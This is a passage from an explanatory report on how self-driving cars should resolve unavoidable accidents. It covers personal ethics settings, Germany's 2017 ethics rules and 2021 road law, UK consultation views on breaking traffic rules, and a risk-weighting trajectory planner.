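If Ben chooses impartial, Anna can reduce her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing selfish. If Ben chooses selfish, she can reduce it from 4 to 3. She therefore chooses selfish whatever she expects him to do. Ben reasons the same way, and both end up with a risk of 3 when they could have had 2. A promise to choose impartial would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it. Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state must step in, preferably through an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly.

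They also gave their own example, which Pan (2022) summarises in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their article. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. A mandatory setting leads to one expected death, and selfish settings to 1.5. These figures make sense if one car holds two people and the other holds one. Impartial cars always sacrifice the person travelling alone. Selfish cars save whoever is in the car that gets to decide, so one person dies half the time and two die the other half.

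The logic is sound, but it depends on several assumptions, one of which is that people care only about their own risk. In the example with Anna and Ben, someone who gives a stranger's risk more than half the weight of their own does better by choosing the impartial setting, whatever the other person chooses. Some survey evidence suggests that many people give strangers less weight than this. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, and people's reluctance to buy harm-minimising cars also suggests that they put their own safety first.

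The argument also assumes that the selfish setting costs nothing extra. If Anna and Ben each disliked paying the insurance premium for that setting more than bearing one unit of risk, both would choose the impartial setting without a mandate. The insurance idea of Contissa and colleagues could therefore solve the dilemma in principle, but it would also let rich people buy priority over everyone else.

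The most doubtful assumption is that everyone faces the same risks. Anna and Ben both have cars, so each can be the one who decides or the one who dies. Someone who always walks can only be the one who dies, and has no setting to change in response. Someone who always rides might be safer if every car were selfish, so Gogoll and Müller's appeal to self-interest would not persuade them. They would need a different argument, that the selfish setting is unfair to pedestrians. This is probably a better argument for restricting the knob, since it does not depend on the numbers in a table.

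Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a mandatory setting, even one chosen by majority vote, wrongly takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual and still uses some people merely as a means to save others. He also thinks utilitarians should worry about its side effects. They usually oppose killing one healthy patient to give organs to five others, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals, and he expects a similar problem with mandatory settings. He prefers cars with no rules for choosing one human life over another.

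This would prevent a car from comparing the value of two people's lives, but it would not make the car neutral. Even a car that always brakes in its lane puts some people at more risk than others, and somebody has to choose that behaviour, even if nobody calls it an ethics setting.

### What the passenger would be agreeing to

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) oppose the knob because it places too much responsibility on users. A car on an egoistic setting might kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have survived, and the user would have to live with having chosen that setting. They also object that developers would still determine what the car does in each mode, and that society might not accept the results. They want legislators to define the car's goals instead.

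The smooth knob could place a heavy burden on users. A passenger might turn it to 0.95 because their own life matters most to them, without realising that this tells the car to kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 6% risk to themselves. Contissa and colleagues say that the passenger has anticipated the danger when setting the knob, but this is true only in a general sense. A knob with a few labels would probably not meet Millar's own standard of informed consent, which requires people to understand what they are choosing.

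The objection about developers is also strong, and the work of Contissa and colleagues helps support it. They consider a car that has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays on course. If it swerves, each of three passers-by has a 60% chance of dying. Staying on course minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 against 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a different rule, based on John Rawls's political philosophy, that minimises the loss of whoever is worst off. Under his rule the car would swerve, because the person at greatest risk would then face a 60% chance of dying instead of 90%.

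Both rules give every life equal weight, so either could be called "impartial". Contissa and colleagues prefer the first. They point out that someone who did not know which of the four people they would be should want the car to stay on course, because their chance of dying would be 22.5% rather than 45%. That argument is reasonable, but the developer, not the passenger who selects "impartial", chooses between the rules and decides what happens in a tie.

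The car's risk estimates come from the developer too. In the earlier example, with the knob at 0.6, the car swerves if it estimates the pedestrian's risk at 90% but stays on course if it estimates 70%. If the true risk was 90% and faulty software reported 70%, the setting and the error together cause the pedestrian's death. Responsibility would not pass entirely to the passenger, and a court would still have to examine the maker's work.

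### Choices that endanger nobody else

The case for the knob is strongest when the passenger is the only person at risk. Robohub mentions an animal lover who would rather hit a wall than a deer. If that person is alone in the car and the road is otherwise empty, the comparison with a patient refusing treatment works well. It also fits a passenger with chest pains who wants to be driven to a hospital, within the speed limit, instead of waiting at the roadside for an ambulance. A manufacturer's greater knowledge of cars is not enough to justify overruling either passenger.

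Nyholm suggests a compromise that would extend this to some choices involving other people. The law would set limits for every car, and within them passengers could choose to be more altruistic than the law requires. An elderly passenger travelling alone could tell the car to protect a child rather than herself. This would not put anyone else in extra danger, provided the manoeuvre is safe for bystanders. The compromise would also avoid the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could choose to be more selfish than the common standard allows.

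However, few choices in traffic are this private. A passenger in a hurry might prefer a route with more unprotected left turns, but oncoming drivers would share the risk. Reed and colleagues report that some respondents to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales would let automated vehicles break the speed limit briefly to avoid a collision, but would not support speeding just because an occupant asked for it.

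## German law on unavoidable accidents

Nyholm's compromise depends on a law that sets limits for every car, and Germany has had one since 2021. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), Germany and France were the first countries to legislate for level-four vehicles. The German clauses on unavoidable accidents closely resemble the rules of a government ethics commission, which relied on a court judgment about hijacked aircraft.

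### The Ethics Commission

The Federal Minister of Transport appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its 14 members included professors of law and philosophy, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and the heads of Germany's automobile club and its federation of consumer organisations. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists, although a badly chosen norm would probably endanger them most.

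The ministry, then known as BMVI, published the results in June 2017. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, of which four matter most for unavoidable accidents:

- Rule 5: Makers should design vehicles so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place, for example by limiting where they drive and by programming them to drive defensively.
- Rule 7: Protecting human life comes first. A vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
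- Rule 8: Nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between two lives, or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
- Rule 9: A vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and nobody may offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

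Even rule 7 can go wrong. The Commission gives two examples, a collision with a road tanker that causes an oil spill and a collision that cuts off a city's electricity. Both count as damage to property, but either could hurt many people. The Commission kept the rule because it works in most cases and engineers can implement it.

Rule 8 partly reflects how German criminal law treats human drivers. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards from the circumstances of the case, and the Commission doubted that anyone could turn such decisions into a general rule in advance.

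It also worried about the driver's freedom. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In an automated car, the programmer makes that choice, so even a correct one isn't the driver's own. This extends Millar's objection to Google in the tunnel case to the state that prescribes the program. The objection is weaker for a driverless taxi, where nobody on board could have made the decision anyway.

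### Human dignity and the hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting victims follows a case on Germany's Aviation Security Act, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, found this incompatible with the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. *Aerial Security Law*, a journal note on the case, gives a second ground, that the federal government had no power to pass such a law. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), confirms that the provision has no legal effect.

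Human dignity is the ground of the judgment that matters for cars. As the Commission summarises it, the state would be using innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others if it shot down the aircraft. The passengers would probably die anyway when the aircraft hit its target, so the judgment bars the state even from shortening innocent lives by a few minutes to save people on the ground. The Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but thought that lawmakers should respect it.

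The Commission thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". A car that swerves away from five people and into a bystander seems to use the bystander as a means of saving them, but the Commission reasoned that a programmer works long before the accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but makes infection less likely for everyone.

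Yet it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It left open the case in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive. Choosing the fewest deaths seemed reasonable there, but the members could not agree and recommended further study. This possible exception is hard to reconcile with the judgment, because the passengers on a hijacked aircraft are also in imminent danger.

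### What the act requires of the vehicle

The government adopted an action plan to implement the Commission's rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Legislation for driverless vehicles followed with the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill to amend the Road Traffic Act and the law on compulsory insurance. Parliament passed it with changes on 20 May 2021, as the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It added nine sections to the Road Traffic Act:

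| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1d | Definitions, including the technical supervisor and the minimal risk condition |
| 1e | The vehicle's technical equipment and the permits it needs |
| 1f | Duties of the keeper, the technical supervisor and the maker |
| 1g | Data that the keeper must store, and who may obtain them |
| 1h | Activating automated driving functions after a vehicle is already on the road |
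| 1i | Trials, which need a permit and constant monitoring |
| 1j | The transport ministry's power to issue detailed ordinances |
| 1k | Exceptions for the armed forces, police, fire brigades and similar services |
| 1l | An evaluation after the end of 2023, and another by 2030 if necessary |

Under section 1d, a vehicle counts as autonomous if it can drive without a driver in a defined operating area, meaning particular public roads that the authorities have approved. The technical supervisor is a human being who can switch off the autonomous driving function from outside the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres. Section 1e requires the vehicle to be able to drive without the supervisor constantly monitoring it.

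The vehicle must also obey traffic law and have an accident-avoidance system, for which section 1e sets three requirements. The system must be designed to prevent and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, such as life, health and property, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give either more weight because of personal characteristics.

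A 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, then the transport ministry, sets out the technical details. To avoid a collision, the vehicle must detect people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all the interests at stake, and predict how everything will move. It may assume that no moving vehicle can brake harder than 10 metres per second squared. It must then manoeuvre accordingly, usually by braking or swerving.

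The ordinance also requires that a vehicle that can save its passengers' lives only by endangering people outside not treat the protection of those people as less important. A knob like the one Contissa and colleagues proposed would be illegal if set to 0.6, which favours the passengers, but the wording does not forbid an altruistic setting. This partly settles the trade-off between passengers and other road users, on which the Moral Machine was least informative.

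### Duties, and who pays

Section 1f divides responsibility for the vehicle between three parties. The maker must assess the vehicle's risks, protect it against hacking throughout its service life, provide training and formally declare that it meets the requirements of section 1e. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) then decides whether to grant an operating permit. For this, the ordinance requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than one driven by a person.

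The keeper, usually the owner or the company operating the vehicle, must maintain it and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The ordinance requires an inspection every day before the vehicle starts work and a fuller one every 90 days. The keeper must also store data about accidents, near misses and manoeuvres the supervisor approved. The Bundestag added a right for injured people to obtain the data they need to pursue a claim.

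The technical supervisor must respond to the vehicle's signals, switch off the driving function when the system indicates the need, and contact the passengers if the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition. This person needs an engineering degree or technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence with no more than three penalty points. Other trained people with at least three years' experience in the field may help. Passengers can also stop the vehicle by switching off the driving function, but the law gives them no say over how the vehicle chooses between people.

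If the vehicle injures someone, the keeper is normally liable even when not at fault. German law usually exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour from this strict liability, but the act removed the exemption for those driving autonomously, such as slow shuttle buses. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.

Victims therefore do not have to prove which line of code caused the crash. The victim's or keeper's insurer may still want to recover the money from the maker, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages call dividing responsibility between insurers and makers a major unresolved challenge. Strict liability ensures that somebody pays, but it does little to establish who deserves blame. The keeper pays first, although the maker's programmers may have determined what the vehicle did.

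### A delivery van in the only lane

The act gives a person a role in some conflicts between traffic rules and other aims. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the only lane on an autonomous shuttle's side of the street. The shuttle could get past by crossing a solid white line, but traffic law forbids this. The procedure is as follows:

1. The shuttle recognises that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights.
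2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, such as crossing the line slowly once the oncoming lane is clear, and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor checks why the shuttle stopped and assesses the proposal. She may approve it only if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. If she approves, the shuttle drives round the van by itself.

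This is a form of remote assistance, in which a person outside the vehicle gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle still does the driving. If the shuttle cannot cope for some other reason, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre herself. The shuttle must check her instruction and stay stopped if following it would endanger anyone, but it may not decide on its own to break a traffic rule.

The supervisor judges only whether a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, is safe. The federal government's bill required her to approve the vehicle's proposal as soon as she had enough data to assess the situation. The Bundestag added an explicit duty to assess the manoeuvre and the condition that it must not endanger road safety. Taken literally, the final wording still obliges her to approve any proposal that meets this condition.

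The same test would resolve part of the question about the ambulance and the man with the walking frame. If a manoeuvre would put the man at risk, the supervisor could approve it only after he was safely across, however urgently the ambulance needed to pass.

A crash that unfolds within a second or two leaves no time to consult a person, so the vehicle applies whatever its makers programmed, subject to the rules on accident avoidance. The act therefore reserves for a person the relatively minor decision about crossing a white line, but not the choice between two lives. This seems backwards if human control is meant to keep the gravest moral decisions in human hands. It makes more sense as a safeguard against vehicles breaking traffic law without human approval.

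### When numbers and probabilities differ

The ban on personal features would require a manufacturer using the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues to remove age and gender before calculating a winner. But the ban does not determine what the vehicle should do instead.

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting either one cyclist or two pedestrians. The number of people in a group is not a personal feature, so the ban does not apply. The act's requirement to reduce harm suggests hitting the cyclist, but the Commission's refusal to offset victims against one another counts against doing so. One maker might program its cars to minimise deaths, another might have them brake without changing lane, and both could plausibly claim to comply with the act.

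An 80-year-old is less likely than a 30-year-old to survive being hit at the same speed. A car that takes this into account will tend to steer towards the younger person, while a car that ignores it will sometimes make the manoeuvre more likely to kill. The Commission's ban on "any distinction" by age seems to forbid using this information. The act prohibits only giving people more weight because of personal features, so a maker could argue that its cars count every life equally and use age only to estimate risk. The Commission's version is probably easier to enforce, since an inspector would only need to check whether the software uses age.

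Giving priority to human life does not solve the problem either. One manoeuvre might carry a 0.1% risk of killing someone and another a 90% risk of breaking someone's leg. If life always came first, the car would have to choose the probable broken leg. It could not even justify setting off, since every journey carries a small risk of death. The ordinance avoids these absurd results by requiring the car to weigh risks, but it does not specify how much each risk counts. The manufacturer has to set those weights, and the KBA has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

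### Programming an unprogrammable dilemma

A more basic objection to Rule 8 is that if nobody can properly program a response to a dilemma, it is unclear what engineers are supposed to do. Even a rule to always brake in the lane is a choice somebody has to make. The Commission recognised this problem in its introduction, where it wrote that programmers have to make decisions because technology cannot yet prevent every accident.

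One defence of rule 8 is that it allows engineers to write a program for dilemmas and rules out only the claim that such a program could be beyond moral criticism. On this reading, a maker has to choose a program without advance permission to kill, just as a driver cannot ask a court for an excuse before setting out. This position is coherent and explains why the Commission wanted an independent public agency to examine accidents afterwards, but it offers little guidance to the engineer who has to finish the software.

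Another defence is that a shuttle travelling slowly along approved roads, well behind the vehicle in front, will rarely face a choice between lives. Rule 5 and the act's approved operating areas are both meant to prevent such choices. If these precautions eliminate nearly all dilemmas, getting the remaining ones slightly wrong matters less. However, driving more slowly involves the same trade-off between safety and delay as Himmelreich's left turns.

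The argument from equal risk reduction is more ambitious, since it would justify a particular kind of program. But it requires the program to reduce everyone's risk equally, which is difficult to achieve. Suppose that, with human drivers, pedestrians and car passengers each face an annual risk of death of 10 in a million. Cars that minimise the number of victims might reduce this to 6 for pedestrians, who often walk alone, and to 3 for passengers, who often travel in groups. Both groups would be safer, but passengers would benefit more.

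The Commission could have required only that everyone benefit. That would fit its comparison with vaccination, since a vaccine need not help everybody equally. But it would weaken the Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, because a fleet could favour groups over people travelling alone. A strict reading of the condition, however, would rule out many useful programs.

The Commission also had to explain why makers should be allowed to sell cars if every killing by an autonomous vehicle is wrong. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the maker escapes liability if it did everything people could reasonably expect to prevent such deaths. This comparison works for faulty sensors or software, but less well for a car that steers towards one person to avoid another, because that car is working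 as designed.

### The law in practice by 2026

Germany has little practical experience with these rules. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported in May 2026 that neither level-three nor level-four systems had reached German roads in significant numbers. The KBA had approved level-three systems for production cars from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but early in 2026 both companies announced they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand. Many German cities were hosting level-four trials in public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year. EU-wide approvals still limited level-four vehicles to small series of up to 1,500.

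In 2025, the government issued a separate ordinance that allows a person to steer a vehicle remotely. That person has a much larger role than the technical supervisor in the delivery van case, where the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. A further bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, dated January 2026, would replace the term "highly or fully automated driving" with "automated driving" to match international usage.

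The accident rules in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance remained in place after it was amended on 12 May 2026. According to the research service, studies and industry statements suggest that the main obstacle to the technology is a lack of internationally harmonised laws and technical standards, which prevents makers from selling the same vehicle profitably outside Germany. The accident rules do not appear to be holding the technology back.

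## Breaking traffic rules for safety and the ethical goal function

German law lets a vehicle propose crossing a solid white line, but a person has to approve it. Reed and colleagues want the vehicle to make such decisions itself, using a formula that elected legislators have approved. This formula, which they call an ethical goal function, defines the vehicle's aims and how much each one counts. They begin their argument with two ordinary traffic offences, speeding and driving on the pavement.

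### Kerbs and speed limits

In November 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or "edge through" pedestrians. Highways Magazine's *driverless car consultation sparks debate* quotes the Commissions as calling these "sample questions" about the broader issue of when such vehicles should be allowed or required to depart from the rules. The Commissions received 178 responses, but only about 120 respondents answered each of these questions.

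British law already makes some allowance for human drivers. Someone who drives off the road to save a life or deal with a similar emergency has a defence in court. The Highway Code, however, advises drivers not to mount the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart counted how many of the 124 respondents expressly supported mounting the pavement for each of three reasons:

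| Reason for mounting the pavement | In favour |
|---|---|
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | 70 (56%) |
| To avoid a collision | 64 (52%) |
| To keep traffic moving | 46 (37%) |

Avoiding a crash may have come second because a car that swerves to avoid a collision hits the kerb at speed, while a car making room for an ambulance can do so at walking pace. Opponents warned that the impact could burst a tyre and the sensors might miss somebody coming out of a garden. Transport Systems Catapult, a British technology centre, said swerving would very rarely be the best option where the limit is 30 miles per hour. Most supporters replied that automated vehicles should have the same options as human drivers.

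Crash data could settle the factual part of this disagreement, but the rest is about values. The road safety charity Brake wrote that pavements are for people, and several respondents refused to trade any pedestrian's safety for smoother traffic.

About 60 of 123 respondents said an automated vehicle should never exceed the speed limit, and a similar number would allow it within the margin that police tolerate, 10% plus 2 miles per hour. Amey, an infrastructure company, described a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the outside lane. The car might have to speed up to return to the inside lane. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety answered that the car's makers should program it to avoid such positions. It also doubted that a maker could escape liability after deliberately programming a car to break the law. Transport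 Systems Catapult feared that any tolerance would become the new limit as makers competed for buyers.

The question about edging through pedestrians shocked many people, and about 60 of 125 respondents strongly opposed the practice. Charles Fox, who studies how vehicles and pedestrians negotiate for space, defended it. He argued that if a car always gives way, people will learn to walk in front of it and it will never get anywhere, so it needs to pose a small but credible threat. Human drivers already pose such a threat without anyone having to write it down, but a programmer would have to specify it as a number.

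These figures show which arguments respondents found convincing, but they don't measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part. The Commissions also received two polls. In a poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% would let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit for safety and 68% would let it do so to keep traffic flowing. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% said an automated vehicle should never mount the pavement. The questions differ, but people's answers probably depend a good deal on whether they imagine themselves as passengers or pedestrians.

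### Overtaking a cyclist

Drivers overtake cyclists far more often than they swerve onto a pavement. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed experts a video of an automated vehicle approaching a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid the car to cross into it. The passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its speed. If that speed is 30 miles per hour, each mile spent behind the cyclist would add two minutes to the trip.

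The researchers invited 35 people through their own networks and referrals, and 18 agreed to take part. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. They answered written questions during an online interview of 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers then separated what each expert wanted a vehicle to do, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for doing it.

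This distinction comes from the theory of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it. The study covers only the first requirement. It identified 13 categories of reasons, including safety, obedience to the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local customs and the environment. Five of them, including the environment, rest on a single expert's remarks, so the list suggests which reasons might matter but is weaker evidence of how widely experts agree on them.

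The experts put safety first but disagreed about how strictly cars should obey traffic law. Several considered obeying traffic rules a moral minimum. One thought that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that meant speeding, when staying within the limit would be more dangerous. The same expert wanted cars to obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them. These two views are compatible if a car may break a rule for safety but not merely because human drivers usually do.

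Suryana and colleagues similarly propose that a vehicle should prioritize safety and normally obey the law, but may deviate in limited, justified ways when strict obedience would undermine important values. This is sensible, but it does not settle the case in the video, in which the main person to gain from crossing the lines is a passenger who is running late. If punctuality is one of the important values, somebody still has to decide how much risk to the cyclist and oncoming drivers is acceptable to save two minutes. The answer can't be zero because, as one expert pointed out, a car that accepted no risk might never move.

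### Why Reed and colleagues want a formula

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an independent expert group, made 20 recommendations to the European Commission. According to Reed and colleagues, three of whom belonged to the group, recommendation 4 calls for careful thought about when vehicles might be allowed to break traffic rules. Recommendation 1 sets the minimum standard that automated vehicles must not cause more physical harm to their users or to others than conventional driving does.

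Reed and colleagues argue that traffic law works for people partly because it is vague. British drivers must show "due care" and "reasonable consideration" for others, and they learn from experience what this means in fog or outside a school. A programmer would have to define these terms explicitly. Police also notice few minor offences and do not prosecute all the ones they do, whereas an automated vehicle records its own speed and would document every breach.

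Special rules for automated vehicles would not help much, in their view. A rule that lets a car mount the kerb in an emergency works only if the car can recognise an emergency, and nobody can list every kind in advance. Letting the car learn from examples instead would, they argue, face three difficulties:

- Crashes are rare and varied, so no set of training examples can cover them all.
- A system that copies good decisions does not learn why they were good, so it has no principle to apply in a new situation.
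- It cannot justify its behaviour afterwards, which matters if a court has to decide who was at fault.

They therefore favour a hybrid design. Learned components handle tasks they are good at, such as recognising objects and keeping the car in its lane. A layer of explicit, human-written instructions supervises them and keeps the car's behaviour within legal and other limits. Where the law is unclear, this layer also needs an exact definition of better and worse behaviour, which the goal function would supply.

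In the case of the ambulance and the man with the walking frame, a goal function could state how much extra risk to a pedestrian is acceptable for each minute saved for a patient. The car would still have to predict how fast the man will walk and calculate the trade-off, but people with authority would already have made the moral decision. The proposal's main attraction is that a car could respond to situations nobody had foreseen without deciding for itself what matters.

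### Who would write the function

Reed and colleagues want legislators to define the ethical goal function because legislators already make traffic law and answer to voters. An international body, such as the United Nations working party on road safety, would set a common format. National ministries would choose the values after consulting citizens and other stakeholders, and would test the results in simulations. Ministries could revise the function after accidents, but passengers could not change it. A car could switch to another country's version at the border.

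Car developers told Reed and colleagues that they would rather have clear guidance than make these decisions themselves. Many respondents to the 2018 consultation also wanted the government to decide. Scotland's Faculty of Advocates questioned whether buyers should choose a car's ethical system "alongside the paint colour and interior trim". Fox reported that a carmaker with a masculine, assertive image had shown interest in programming its cars to behave that way towards other road users. A trade body for car dealers disagreed and expected competition to improve the ethics of these systems.

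The function could count more than deaths and injuries. Reed and colleagues use a framework called augmented utilitarianism, in which the score can also depend on who acts, what they do and how others perceive it. A legislature could therefore treat swerving into someone as worse than failing to avoid them, even if the injuries are the same. However, the framework leaves it entirely to society to decide which of these factors matter and how much.

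They would probably apply the function all the time, because restricting it to exceptional situations would again require defining those situations. Yet they also want makers to be able to offer comfortable or sporty driving styles, which is hard to combine with a function that always applies. If the function ranks every possible manoeuvre, the maker has little left to choose. If it only sets outer limits, a sporty car might pass cyclists faster and closer than a comfortable one, and the maker would again be deciding how much risk cyclists bear.

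### A planner that distributes risk

Reed and colleagues do not provide a formula. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do, and they have released the software. Their planner repeats four steps throughout the journey:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user.
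2. It sorts the paths by quality. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost, based on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no path is acceptable, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 0.5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.004. The planner calculates the probability from a neural network's predictions of where other people will move. Using American crash data, the planner estimates harm from the speed and mass of those involved and the angle and area of impact, but not from anyone's age or gender. It uses a separate harm model for pedestrians and cyclists because they have no bodywork to protect them.

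The maximum acceptable risk is one of five ethical principles in the planner. In one illustration, it stops the car from overtaking a cyclist because staying behind is safer. The other four principles determine the cost of risk:

- Overall risk is the average risk to all road users.
- Equality is measured by the average difference in risk between each pair of road users. A smaller difference is better.
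- Priority for the worst-off means reducing the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

The planner weights the scores for overall risk, equality and the worst-off separately, adds them together, and subtracts a discount for responsibility. The discount is meant to discourage people from stepping in front of a car because they know it will stop, the problem Fox had raised. It can also be unfair. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone may run into the road out of carelessness or because an attacker is chasing them, and the software can't be expected to distinguish between the two.

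They compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Each drove through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The ethical and selfish planners both made everyone safer than the standard one did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists and only slightly more on its own passengers. These comparisons use the 100 highest risks in each group, since most risks were close to zero.

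The results suggest that a car can protect people outside it without making those inside much worse off. The accident results were less clear, because there were few accidents and other road users as a whole suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The simulated road users also followed fixed courses whatever the car did, so Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility principle. It is therefore unknown whether the discount would change how pedestrians behave.

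### One pedestrian and one passenger

The principles can conflict. In an invented example, a car can take path A, which puts most of the risk on a pedestrian, or path B, which splits it equally between the pedestrian and the passenger. For simplicity, the score for the worst-off here is the largest risk, not the greatest possible harm.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.004 | 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003 |
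| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Average risk | 0.0025 | 0.003 |
| Difference between the two | 0.003 | 0 |
| Largest risk | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Cost with equal weights | 0.0095 | 0.006 |

On path B, either the car (0.001) or a van it forces off course (0.002) could hit the pedestrian, for a total of 0.003.

Path A has the lower total risk, 0.005 against 0.006. Path B is better for the person in most danger and treats the two people equally. If the three principles have equal weight, the car takes path B. It would take path A only if average risk counted more than eight times as much as each of the other two principles.

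Path B seems fairer, because the pedestrian gains nothing from the passenger's trip. The German Ethics Commission's rule protecting people who did not create the risk also supports path B. But giving weight to equality can lead to bad results. Suppose path B is blocked and the only alternative to path A is path C, which exposes each person to a risk of 0.0045. With equal weights, path C has a lower cost (0.009) than path A, so the car would choose it even though it is more dangerous for both people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A legislature could avoid the problem by giving equality no weight, since priority for the worst-off already ranks path B above path A and path A above path C.

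### Agreeing on the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues tested equal weights only as an example and say that society should agree on the actual weights. Legislatures settle divided questions by majority vote, and speed limits already trade risk against travel time. The even split over speeding in 2018 therefore shows only that many people would dislike the result, not that agreement is impossible.

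Legislators may find it harder to know what they are voting for. Most people have some opinion about whether a pedestrian should bear more risk than a passenger, but hardly anyone has one about whether average risk should count eight times as much as equality. Simulations would help by letting a parliament compare expected injuries and delays under several sets of weights. However, two sets might give almost the same results in every simulated case but different results in a real one.

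Researchers have not settled the underlying questions either. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes driving ethics as hard to define objectively, and therefore hard to measure and control. It proposes a planner that can switch between road users' views of risk, but somebody must still decide whose view the car should take. Geisslinger and colleagues would consider letting individual users choose, whereas Reed and colleagues reject this for the same reasons they reject the ethical knob.

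A limit on risk would be easier to legislate than a set of weights. One respondent to the 2018 consultation suggested a rule that would cap a vehicle's risk of harming a pedestrian and let makers decide how to comply. A limit of 0.0035 would rule out path A without any weights. Politicians could debate the limit much as they debate speed limits, but it would not help a car choose between two paths that both satisfy it. Britain's later Automated Vehicles Act relies on more general safety principles.

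### Choices inside the formula

Even if a legislature agreed on the weights, the formula would contain other moral choices that look like technical details. For example, the planner uses average risk, but an engineer could replace it with total risk. Both measures rank the two paths in the same order, but with total risk, path A would win once risk counted more than four times as much as the other principles, instead of eight times.

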